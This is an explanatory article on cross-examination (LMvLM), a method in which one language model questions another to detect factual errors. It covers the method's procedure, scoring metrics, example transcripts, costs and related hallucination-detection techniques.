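# Cross-examining language models to find factual errors

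## Why a false claim may be exposed by questions

Cross-examination looks for factual errors in a language model's writing by questioning the model further. It tests one claim at a time, where a claim is a single factual statement, such as that Bailey Peninsula lies in Antarctica. One language model, the examiner, writes questions for another, the examinee, which made the claim. If the examinee's answers contradict the claim or one another, the examiner has grounds to reject the claim as false. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method and calls it LMvLM.

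Language models need such a check because they write by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and a false sentence can be as likely and as fluent as a true one. Chatbots also tend to present all their claims with the same confidence, which Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* attributes to how their makers build them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models guess when unsure, as students do on hard exam questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) still finds confident, plausible falsehoods in state-of-the-art systems.

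How often language models make factual errors depends heavily on what they are asked. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately hard test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A simulated user added two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the model was instructed to cite sources for its factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not support it, so some of these claims may be true but badly sourced. *HALLUHARD* also reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions. Errors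 have become concentrated in obscure and detailed matters, where users are least able to notice them.

### From falsehood to contradiction

The hypothesis behind cross-examination is that a false claim is more likely than a true one to conflict with other things the same model states. In symbols:

P(contradiction | claim is false) > P(contradiction | claim is true)

A contradiction is a pair of statements by the examinee that cannot both be true.

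True statements never contradict each other, so if the examinee answers every question correctly, only a false claim can contradict its answers. Cross-examination also assumes that a model with one fact wrong has most of the surrounding facts right, or at least does not have them wrong in a way that fits the false claim. This assumption seems reasonable when the false claim was a guess, because a guess has little connection to the answers the model will give when the question is reworded.

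Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner opens with four questions. When asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee now answers Hymenaeus. It also says that Hera is the wife of Zeus, which is irrelevant, and that she is the goddess of marriage, which if anything supports the original claim. The examinee gives the same answer to a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim. Only some of the questions helped expose the claim, and even the decisive conflict depends on reading "the god of marriage" as a title that only one deity holds.

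The examiner compares the examinee's statements with each other, so the method needs no encyclopedia, source document or answer key, and Cohen and colleagues say they assume none. It can therefore be used where no reference text exists or where one is hard to find. But without a reference, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false, and the false one may be the later answer rather than the original claim.

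### Consistency as evidence

Researchers had seen language models contradict themselves before chatbots were built on them. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, so that each fact could be worded in several ways. For example, a television series "premiered on" a network or "originally aired on" it. BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, even though the researchers had limited it to a list of plausible answers.

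They also split the facts by whether the model seemed to have stored them, judged by whether at least one wording drew the right answer. BERT-large was consistent on 65.2% of pairs for facts it seemed to have stored and 48.1% for the rest. The other six models showed gaps of 12 to 17 points in the same direction. If anything, the comparison is biased against the hypothesis, because a model that gives many different answers has more chances to hit the right one by luck and be counted as having stored the fact. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American, holds that true and untrue make no difference to a language model. If that were literally so, cross-examination would not work. The gap suggests that his claim is too strong, at least for these models, but they are small and old, and the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones.

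A consistent answer can still be false. In the same results, nearly half of the pairs agreed even where the model never found the right answer. BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues print, although the product's name contains the right answer. They also tested a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time. When they trained a smaller BERT model to agree across wordings and left out the ordinary word-prediction training, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Current chat models also give some false answers every time they are asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies these "self-consistent errors".

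Inconsistency can also be put to work. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, found that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, accepted both that one is a number that comes before zero and that one is a number that comes after zero. They drew on Socrates, whose maieutic method brings out what a person's beliefs imply and discards the hypotheses that lead to contradiction. Their program asks the model to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false, then treats each explanation as a new statement and asks again. A branch stops when it reaches a statement that the model judges one way and whose negation it judges the other way. The program scores the model's belief in such a statement as

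belief = (p − q) / (p + q)

where p is the probability of the answer "True" to the statement and q the probability of "True" to its negation. A model that accepts both equally gets a belief of zero. A solver then looks for the assignment of true and false to all the statements that respects as much of this weighted evidence as possible, including the logical links between statements. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements, accuracy rose from 60.3% with plain prompting to 85.2%; the best competing prompting method reached 75.4%.

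In maieutic prompting, a fixed procedure generates statements and an algorithm resolves the conflicts between them. Cohen and colleagues use a language model for both tasks. This examiner chooses its own questions, may ask follow-up questions after reading the answers, and then gives a verdict in words. The examiner and examinee can be the same model with different instructions, so the examiner doesn't need to know more than the examinee.

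### The witness who does not know

The term "cross-examination" comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer asks a witness questions meant to draw out conflicting statements. If two statements conflict, at least one of them is false. Cohen and colleagues quote the line "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" from Billy Wilder's 1957 film *Witness for the Prosecution*.

The comparison with a lying witness explains the procedure better than it explains the error. A lying witness knows the truth and has to keep it out of an invented story, and good questions expose conflicts between the two. A model may not know the truth. According to Kalai and colleagues, it is guessing, so it has no story to protect. If the guess changes when the question changes, the examiner has detected ignorance rather than deceit. Cohen and colleagues treat inconsistency as a signal that the examinee is uncertain of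 its claim.

A model that picked up a falsehood from its training text may repeat it consistently, and questions will expose it only if they touch on something the model has right that conflicts with it. Researchers at Oxford made a similar distinction in a 2024 study in *Nature*, described in Scientific American. They targeted only "confabulations", arbitrary errors that come from the randomness in how a model generates text, and excluded errors that come from wrong training data or failed reasoning. Their method asks one question several times and has a second model group the answers by meaning. If three answers put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one puts it in Rome, the Rome answer is suspect. Cross-examination also varies the questions, so in principle it can expose some errors that repeating one question would miss.

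In cross-examination, one model makes a claim and the other only asks questions, whereas in a debate two models defend opposing answers before a judge. Fact-checking by retrieval also differs, because it takes its evidence from outside the model. For example, SAFE, a checker that Fan and colleagues describe, turns each claim into Google searches and judges it by the results. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a comparison of two texts, such as an article and its summary. A model writes yes-or-no questions from each text and answers them from the other.

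### Scoring an examiner

Suppose an examinee has made ten claims, four of them false. An examiner questions it about each one and rejects five.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 1 |
| True claims | 2 | 4 |

The base rate is the share of false claims among all the claims examined, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are really false: 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects: 3 out of 4, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

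F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.67 in the example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an examiner cannot make up for very poor precision with perfect recall.

An F1 score is nearly impossible to interpret without the base rate of false claims, because an examiner that rejects every claim can still score well when false claims are common. If four of ten claims are false, rejecting all ten unread gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 0.57. Base rates varied widely in the 2023 experiments. ChatGPT's claims were false 19.1% of the time on LAMA, a collection of simple facts, while those of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, were false 75.1% of the time on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Rejecting everything would score an F1 of 0.32 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

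The probability that a rejected claim is false also depends on the base rate. The examiner in the example rejects three-quarters of the false claims and one-third of the true ones, so a false claim is 2.25 times as likely to be rejected. Before questioning, the odds that a claim was false were 4:6. Multiplying by 2.25 gives the odds for a rejected claim, 3:2, or a precision of 60%. Acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 60% to 80%. If the examiner keeps the same rejection rates but questions an examinee that is wrong in only one claim out of ten, a rejection raises the odds that a claim is false from 1:9 to 1:4. Recall is still 75%, but precision drops to 20%, meaning that four out of five rejected claims are true.

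## How an examination runs

LMvLM consists of a few fixed prompts and a short program that passes text between two language models. In each call, the program sends a model some text and gets a reply. The models keep no memory between calls, so the program must resend the claim and any earlier answers whenever a model needs them. Cohen and colleagues divide an examination into three stages: setup, follow-up questions and decision. None requires training a model.

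### Turning an answer into a claim

The examiner needs a complete statement to question, because a bare answer such as "Antarctica" is neither true nor false. Cohen and colleagues worked with public sets of questions and answers, so they had the examinee put its answer into a sentence. After a question such as "Where is Bailey Peninsula located?" they added the instruction "Please phrase your answer as a claim." If the set contained an unfinished sentence instead, the examinee completed it to make the claim. Cohen and colleagues dropped ambiguous or unclear claims.

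A model prompted for a full sentence may include details that the prompt didn't request. One examinee generated the claim that the Irish songwriter and musician Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". Its later answers described Findon as British and named two co-writers, and the examiner rejected the claim because of the co-writers. Cohen and colleagues classed the claim as correct in their May 2023 preprint, but as only partly correct, and therefore false, in the December conference version. Each added detail gives later answers more to contradict and makes it harder to judge whether a rejection was right.

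Someone who wants to check a finished text would have to split it into single claims first. LMvLM has no step for this.

### The three stages

In the setup stage, the program gives the examiner its role and the claim, and the examiner returns its first questions. The program passes these to the examinee with the instruction "Please answer the following questions regarding your claim." The examinee returns its answers.

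In the follow-up stage, the program shows the examiner the answers and asks, "Do you have any follow-up questions? Please answer with Yes or No." If the examiner answers "Yes", the program asks what the questions are and sends them to the examinee. It then shows the examiner the new answers and asks whether it has more questions. The stage ends when the examiner answers "No" or after five turns.

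In the decision stage, the program prompts the examiner to draw a conclusion from the interviewee's answers and judge the claim correct or incorrect. An unclear reply counts as a rejection.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode, where a plus sign joins pieces of text:

```
EXAMINE(claim):
    role      = setup prompt + claim
    questions = EXAMINER(role)
    answers   = EXAMINEE(claim + "Please answer..." + questions)
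    record    = questions + answers
    turns     = 0

    while turns < 5:
        reply = EXAMINER(role + record + "Any follow-up questions?")
        if reply is "No": leave the loop
        questions = EXAMINER(role + record + "What are they?")
        answers   = EXAMINEE(claim + record + questions)
        record    = record + questions + answers
        turns     = turns + 1

    verdict = EXAMINER(role + record + decision prompt)
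    if verdict contains "incorrect" or "not correct": return REJECT
    if verdict contains "correct": return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

The program has to look for "incorrect" before "correct", because the longer word contains the shorter one.

Cohen and colleagues leave a programmer some choices. Their pseudocode has no turn limit. They give a limit of five in a footnote but do not say whether the first questions count as a turn; the version above counts only follow-up rounds. They write that the examinee receives the questions one at a time, but in all four ChatGPT transcripts they print, it answers five numbered questions in a single reply. According to their text, the examinee sees the output of previous rounds during follow-up, but their pseudocode passes on only the latest answers. The version above follows the text. This choice may affect the result, since an examinee that can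 read its earlier answers can repeat them.

### "Prove it wrong" or "verify it"

Cohen and colleagues wrote a different setup prompt for each examiner. They asked GPT-3 to imagine trying to prove a claim wrong and told it that it could ask any question to do so. They told ChatGPT to verify the claim by asking short questions to gather background information, and to keep asking for as long as it was unsure.

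The prompts never include an instruction to look for contradictions, and the setup prompts do not mention that the answers will come from the model that made the claim. The examiner has to infer that a conflict between the claim and the answers matters, and it can instead judge the claim using its own knowledge of the subject.

An examiner told to refute a claim may ask loaded questions. In one transcript, the examinee correctly claimed that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the United States Capitol. The examiner, GPT-3, began by asking what the "actual figure" on the building was, which hints that the claim is wrong. The examinee described a bronze statue of the goddess Freedom. GPT-3 then asked whether people know the figure as the Statue of Freedom. The examinee said no and called it the Statue of Liberty, and GPT-3 rejected the true claim. One transcript isn't enough to establish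 that the word "actual" caused the mistake, especially since the second question was fairly neutral.

There is better evidence that loaded wording can change a model's answers. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. Each question names either the right answer or a wrong one, and its wording includes an assumption about that answer. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the framing changed, even though the evidence stayed the same. A hostile examiner could therefore create the contradictions it is looking for. If this happened with true claims, precision would fall. An examiner told to verify claims may instead lead the examinee to confirm a false one, which would lower recall.

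The instruction may also influence the verdict directly, because it is still in the examiner's context when the examiner decides. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same claims and candidate evidence, and changed only whether the instruction was neutral, emphasised supporting evidence or emphasised refuting evidence. Across their experiments, the changes measurably altered the models' judgements and the evidence they used. The largest model had only about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The models also had written evidence, whereas an examiner in LMvLM has only the examinee's answers.

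The 2023 results don't show how much the setup prompt mattered, because the examiner model changed along with it. GPT-3 rejected a larger share of true claims than ChatGPT did on all four question sets, which fits the idea that a prompt to prove claims wrong causes needless rejections. But GPT-3 also rejected a smaller share of false claims, which such a prompt is unlikely to cause. It was probably the weaker examiner regardless of the prompt. A fair comparison would give both prompts to the same model, but Cohen and colleagues report no such test. Anyone building an examiner today should test both wordings on claims with known answers before relying on either.

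### One model in both parts

Cohen and colleagues tested three pairings, in which GPT-3 examined GPT-3, ChatGPT examined ChatGPT, and ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B. One model can play both roles because the roles exist only in the text that the program sends. The program keeps a separate history for each role. The examiner's history opens with its role and the claim, while the examinee's opens with the claim alone and never includes the instruction to verify or refute it.

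Cohen and colleagues consider self-examination the cleaner setting because the examiner and the examined model have the same knowledge. When ChatGPT rejects a claim by LLaMA-7B, it may do so because it has more knowledge than LLaMA-7B. That explanation is weaker when ChatGPT examines itself, but still possible. A model can give a wrong answer and still classify that answer as wrong in a different prompt, so the examiner could reach the right verdict without help from the questions.

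### The Hera examination, turn by turn

The table shows how the claim "The Greek god of marriage is Hera" is examined in Cohen and colleagues' preprint, with the questions and answers shortened.

| Stage | Question | Answer | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Who is the Greek god of marriage? | Hymenaeus | **Contradicts it** |
| Setup | Who is the wife of Zeus? | Hera | None |
| Setup | Does Hera have any link to marriage? | Yes, she is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family | Loosely supports it |
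| Setup | Do other gods or goddesses have such a link? | Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia, besides Hymenaeus and Hera | Makes a single "god of marriage" less plausible |
| Follow-up | What was the role of Hymenaeus? | God of marriage | Repeats the contradiction |

When the examiner simply turned the claim into a question, the examinee gave a different name. This first answer already contradicted the claim, so the examiner could have stopped there.

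The second stage allows follow-up questions like the one about Hymenaeus, which a fixed list could have included only if its writer had expected the name to come up. The question also gave the examinee a chance to withdraw its new answer, which it didn't do. But standing by the answer is weak confirmation if the earlier response naming Hymenaeus was still in the examinee's context.

To fit the supportive third answer into its verdict, the examiner distinguished the god of marriage, Hymenaeus, from the goddess, Hera. The examinee did not draw this distinction when it made the claim.

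The printed Hera exchange may be simpler than the original. In the conference version, Cohen and colleagues replaced the Hera example with the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to sport a beard. Their diagram shows a question about portraits of Augustus as a follow-up, but in the full transcript it is one of the five opening questions, and there is no follow-up. They print no full transcript for Hera, so readers can't check that exchange the same way.

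### Newer ways to question and stop

In the Hera examination, the examiner has to detect any conflict between an answer and the claim. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that defines in advance what would count as a conflict. It starts with a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and the model's explanation. The system breaks the question and explanation into subject-predicate-object units, looks for patterns in them, and writes yes-or-no questions. For each yes-or-no question, it records the reply that would be consistent with the explanation, and a separate checker compares the actual reply with the expected one. Setting the expected replies in advance makes contradictions easier to identify but rules out open questions, such as who the god of marriage is. The system tests whether a model's explanation is consistent, not whether a factual claim is true.

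*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) changed the stopping rule. A model called the prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and defends it with three to five statements, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. At every turn, a second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest statement. The prover replies to a challenge and may change its answer. The procedure treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

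The verifier can therefore end the questioning with a verdict at any turn, whereas an LMvLM examiner must first indicate that it has no more questions, then give its verdict in a separate call. If the verifier is still issuing challenges when it reaches its turn limit, normally twelve, the attempt counts as a rejection. An LMvLM examiner that reaches its limit still gives a verdict based on the answers it has.

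An attempt that ends on the verifier's turn *t* takes 2*t* calls, including the call that produces the original answer. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, Sedoc and colleagues report an average of roughly three calls per question. An attempt takes at least two calls and each challenge adds two more, so at least about half the attempts must have ended before the verifier challenged anything. In those attempts, the verifier judged a written argument, and the prover had no chance to contradict itself. The number of calls is low largely because this questioning was left out.

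### Size and cost

Cohen and colleagues counted six to seven questions in an average examination, with one to two rounds of follow-up.

| Examiner and examinee | Questions in total | Follow-up rounds | Questions per follow-up round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT | 7.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B | 6.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

These averages imply that the examiner asked about five questions at the start and only one or two later. The total number of questions varied widely between examinations, with a standard deviation of 2.8 for ChatGPT examining itself and more than four in the other pairings. The four printed transcripts with GPT-3 as examiner contain only two questions each, far fewer than its average. ChatGPT asked follow-up questions for more rounds than GPT-3, as expected from an instruction to continue until sure, though the models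 may also differ in this. These counts are from 2023, and there appear to be no newer ones for LMvLM itself.

The number of calls follows from the procedure. Suppose that the claim already exists, the examinee answers each batch of questions in one reply, and no call fails. Every examination then needs one call for the first questions, one for the answers, one for the final "No" and one for the verdict. Each follow-up round adds three more: the examiner's "Yes", its new questions and the examinee's answers. With *f* follow-up rounds, the total is

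calls = 4 + 3*f*

The Hera examination, with one follow-up round, would take seven calls. An examination with no follow-up takes four. One that reaches the limit of five rounds takes 18 rather than 19, because it needs no final "No". The averages in the table give 7.9 to 9.7 calls per claim, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 calls for 1,000 claims.

If the program sends each question in a separate call to the examinee, the average rises to between 12 and 14 calls per claim, or 12,000 to 14,000 for 1,000 claims. Writing the claims would add another 1,000 calls. Examining each claim three times and taking a vote would roughly triple the number of calls used for questioning.

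The 2023 version was cheap to run. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) puts the price of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in these experiments, at about $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Judging from the length of the printed transcripts, my guess is that an average call involves 500 tokens of input and output together. At ten calls per claim, checking one claim would then cost one cent, and checking 1,000 would cost about $10. Later calls cost more because the program resends the growing record each time.

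*HalluJudge* (2026) gives a rough guide to the cost with newer models. Asking a model once whether an automatically written comment on program code was a hallucination cost an average of $0.004 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Google's Gemini 3. At those prices, examining 1,000 claims with ten calls each would cost about $40 and $90 respectively. These estimates may be too high, because each judgement used about 3,000 input tokens and most calls in an examination would need far fewer. They could be too low for a model that writes out long reasoning before each reply.

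The number of calls is not unusual for a method that uses a model repeatedly. Sedoc and colleagues count eight calls for taking the most common of eight sampled answers, and nine for a debate among three copies of a model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares a single judge, which needs one call per claim, with a hearing among several model roles, which may need up to 48. Cohen and colleagues still list cost as a limitation of LMvLM, and they tested only 1,000 questions from each set because large models were expensive to run.

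Waiting time may matter more than price in a live chat. A program can examine many claims at once, but the calls within one examination must run in sequence because each depends on the previous reply. Asking the examiner to either write its next questions or reply "none" would save one call per follow-up round. This shortcut would need testing too, because a model asked to write questions might continue for longer than one asked only to answer "Yes" or "No".

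## What the examiner asks

The LMvLM prompts leave the choice of questions to the examiner. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see what ChatGPT and GPT-3 asked in that role. For each model, they took six examinations with a correct verdict and six with a wrong one from each of the four question sets. They found five recurring kinds of question. The table gives their examples, slightly shortened.

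| Kind of question | Claim | Question | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the claim | The first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001 | In which year did the first film come out? | About 60% of examinations |
| Repeating a question in other words | Wendy Riss wrote the screenplay for *Winner* | What is the screenwriter's name? Who has the credit for the screenplay? | About half of examinations |
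| Testing an implication | Ben Affleck directed *The Town* | Is Ben Affleck known for directing any movies? | 87.5% of ChatGPT's correct detections, 70% of GPT-3's |
| Breaking the claim into parts | Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children | What is their birth order? What are their ages? Who comes second? | About 75% of ChatGPT's examinations, 10% of GPT-3's |
| Asking for sources | Bill Blake wrote the screenplay for *Cover Up* | Is there any evidence or documentation for this? | About 30% of examinations |

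These percentages may not hold for examinations in general, because half of this sample consists of failures, whereas both examiners usually reached the right verdict. Some of them also rest on very few cases. GPT-3 broke the claim into parts in a tenth of its 48 examinations, or about five, but in a third of its correct detections, so there can't have been more than about 15 correct detections.

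How often the examiner asks each kind of question is weak evidence of which kinds work. Cohen and colleagues report how often implication tests appear in correct detections, but not how often they appear in failures. ChatGPT broke claims into parts in 70% of its correct detections and 75% of its examinations overall, so this kind of question was no more common when it succeeded. The frequencies also don't show whether the examiner uses the answers at all when it gives its verdict.

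### Asking for the same fact again

The simplest test turns the claim into a question. GPT-3 generated the claim that the "Croatian composer" Igor Stravinsky came from Zagreb. When the examiner asked for his birthplace, GPT-3 answered Oranienbaum, in Russia, so the examiner rejected the claim. Rephrasing the question exposes errors that depend on the original wording, including many guesses.

Rewording a claim as a question can't expose an error if the model repeats the error in its answer. An octahedron has six vertices, but ChatGPT claimed that it has eight, and answered eight again when the examiner asked for the number.

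The examiner can ask the same question twice in different words and compare the answers. If the examinee names two different screenwriters for *Winner*, it is probably guessing, regardless of which name was in the claim. But if both questions are in one message, the examinee can copy its first answer, so matching answers only weakly support the claim.

### Testing what follows from the claim

In an implication test, the examiner asks about something that must be true if the claim is true. If the examinee denies it, the examinee has contradicted the claim. The question can be about a different fact from the claim, so it may expose an error that the examinee would repeat if asked about the claim directly.

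ChatGPT claimed, for example, that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to sport a beard. The usual answer is Hadrian, who ruled a century later. For the claim to be true, Augustus must have been an emperor with a beard, and no earlier emperor can have had one. ChatGPT, examining itself, opened with five questions:

- Who was Augustus?
- What is a Roman emperor?
- Was it common for emperors to wear beards?
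- Who were the emperors before Augustus?
- Do any historical records or paintings show Augustus with a beard?

The examinee answered that Augustus was the first to hold the title and that the rulers before him were leaders of the Republic. Since no one before him had held it, the claim depended only on whether he had a beard. In its last answer, the examinee said that no known record or painting showed him with one and that he had promoted a clean-shaven look. The examiner then rejected the claim.

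The examiner did not ask who the first bearded emperor was in any of its five questions. If it had, the examinee might have answered "Augustus" again. The question about portraits drew on other knowledge, which conflicted with the claim. The examiner also asked how common beards were and cited the answer in its verdict, but this question was much less useful, because even if beards were rare, some emperor could have been the first to wear one.

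Implication tests fail when the wrong answer has the same property as the right one. Ben Affleck directed *The Town*. Asking whether the person named in a claim is known for directing could expose a claim that a chef directed the film, but not a claim that another well-known director did. If nine out of ten plausible wrong answers are also known directors, the question can expose at most one false claim in ten. A good implication test uses a property that few of the wrong answers have.

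The examinee may also support a claim with a false answer. In one transcript, the examiner tested the correct claim that Lee Daniels produced *Precious* by asking whether he had won awards for producing it. The examinee said he had won awards including the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2010, which actually went to *The Hurt Locker*. The mistake did no harm here, but a similar answer could support a false claim. The question was also a poor test, since someone can produce a film without winning awards for it.

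Breaking a claim into parts exposes errors in combining facts. The Pevensie children, from C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, are Peter, Susan, Edmund and Lucy, from oldest to youngest. A model may be able to list them in this order and still pick Edmund as the second oldest. If it has to list the children by age, its own list contradicts the claim. But if the list is also wrong, it may agree with the claim. A simple fact such as a birthplace has no useful parts to ask about. ChatGPT used such questions far more often than GPT-3.

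### How good are the questions?

*Cross-Examiner* directly measures question quality, though for explanations rather than factual claims. In its main example, one dinner guest donates items for an auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model under test, Flan-UL2, chose the guest with the flyers. A good follow-up is "Is donating items giving?" To be consistent with its choice, the model would have to answer no.

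The experiment began with 20 questions from a test of social bias. Eight people rated the follow-up questions, three to a question. A follow-up got two points if it was a coherent yes-or-no question, a third point if it could reveal a contradiction, and a fourth if the system had also recorded the correct expected answer.

The best version of the system, which extracts facts from the explanation before writing questions, earned the full four points on 45.0% of its attempts. The best result for a language model working alone was 38.3%. Both used Meta's Llama-3. The system made two attempts per starting question and the model alone made three, so the results are roughly 18 good questions out of 40 and 23 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

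The two methods failed in different ways. The extraction system produced no usable question in 30.0% of its attempts, compared with 6.7% for the model alone. A program can detect and discard these failures. But 45.0% of the questions the model wrote alone got only two points because they were proper questions that could not reveal a contradiction. Such questions are harder to filter out, and an LMvLM examiner may ask many of them.

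The extraction system wrote worse questions when asked for more at once. Averaged over all its versions, the share with full marks was 37.5% when it was asked for one question, 32.5% for two and 21.7% for three. Questions also tended to be better when the explanation had more sentences. An LMvLM examiner usually has only a single sentence to start from.

### Asking for sources

Asking for sources can expose an error if the examinee replies that it knows of no evidence, as it did about the beard of Augustus. A reply that sources exist is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the examinee can invent sources and nobody looks them up.

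GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 named Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. The examiner then asked for proof, and GPT-3 described official documents from Sporting confirming the transfer, as well as news articles and interviews. No such transfer took place, so GPT-3 had made up this proof, but the examiner relied on it and rejected the true claim.

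A reply supports a claim only to the extent that the reply is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the examiner asks a model whether it has sources for each claim, and it says "yes" for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. In the HALLUHARD results, even models from late 2025 with web search still often cited sources that did not exist or did not support their claims.

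Asking for details about a particular source is more revealing. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each model list five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, then searched Bing for the exact titles. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and ChatGPT 59.6%.

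For the direct question, the researchers asked the model ten times whether the work exists and counted the "yes" answers. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. They expected the authors to stay the same for a real work and to change for an invented one. In their illustration, a model answers that a survey of communication complexity exists, but names three authors in one session and two completely different ones in another.

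They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a real title gets a higher score than an invented one. Guessing would give 0.5. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question did better than all three direct wordings. For GPT-4, the indirect question scored 0.878 and the best direct wording scored 0.887. Indirect questions may matter less for stronger models, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence of that. Combining both kinds of question gave the best result for every model.

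Indirect questions fail when an invented title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented the book *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real work if the model knows the title but not who wrote it.

The examiners in Cohen and colleagues' transcripts ask only whether evidence exists or what other sources there are. An examiner could instead have the examinee name a source, then ask in separate sessions who wrote it. Conflicting answers could reveal an invented source, but even a real source may not support the claim.

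### Working back from the answer

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a question, then ask a model to reconstruct the question from that answer. If the answer is a cast of actors, for example, the model has to work out which film they appeared in, and if the cast is wrong, it should arrive at a different film.

The original prompt contains a few examples, each with a question followed by its answer. The program swaps the order within each pair, adds the new answer at the end and has the model write the missing question. It does this five times, usually with more randomness each time. An embedding model then turns the original question *q* and the reconstructions *q*₁ to *q*₅ into lists of numbers, which are similar when the questions have similar meanings. The score is the average similarity,

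score = [cos(*q*, *q*₁) + … + cos(*q*, *q*₅)] / 5

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The program flags the answer as false if the score is below 0.91.

Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. They counted a cast as wrong if it overlapped with the true one by less than 80%. GPT-3 got 37% of the casts wrong, and the smallest Llama 2 model got 87% wrong. GPT-3 made no mistakes on the capitals, so they are of little use for judging the method on that model.

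SelfCheckGPT asks the original question again several times and checks whether the new answers support the first. Having GPT-3 reconstruct the question from the answer was a more accurate way to detect false answers about films and books. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers passed, was between 67% and 79%, depending on the model that had answered. This was 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SelfCheckGPT's.

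Part of this lead probably comes from the choice of threshold. In the same six comparisons, the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was only 0.004 to 0.053 higher. Reversing the question might still help, because it might avoid the association that caused the original mistake. Yehuda and colleagues saw many cases in which SelfCheckGPT classified a false answer as true because the repeated answers contained the same mistake as the first.

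The check sometimes missed an invented answer because the model could still reconstruct the original question from it. Using three different models for the reconstruction made this less common. A mostly correct answer also tends to pass, because a cast list with one wrong actor still identifies the right film.

The method works badly when many questions share an answer. The answer to "Where is Bailey Peninsula?" is "Antarctica", but nobody could recover the question from that answer alone. A reversed question is therefore most useful for claims with several distinctive details, but many of the short factual claims in the LMvLM experiments have only one.

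### Do follow-up questions help?

An examiner can choose most of these questions before it receives any answers. Cohen and colleagues removed the follow-up stage and reran the examinations to see what that stage adds.

The large reported loss is measured against a majority vote over three examinations of each claim. When GPT-3 examined itself on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users, F1 fell from 78 with that vote to 68.3. A single examination scored 68.5, a difference of only 0.2 points.

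Cohen and colleagues do not say whether the version without follow-up questions was a single examination or a vote. It was probably a single examination, because their three examinations differed only because the program sampled different follow-up questions, and without those questions they would have been identical. The table compares the F1 of single examinations before and after the follow-up questions were removed.

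| Examiner and examinee | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT | 76.7 → 75.1 | 76.8 → 75.5 | 74.7 → 73.4 | 80.2 → 77.4 |
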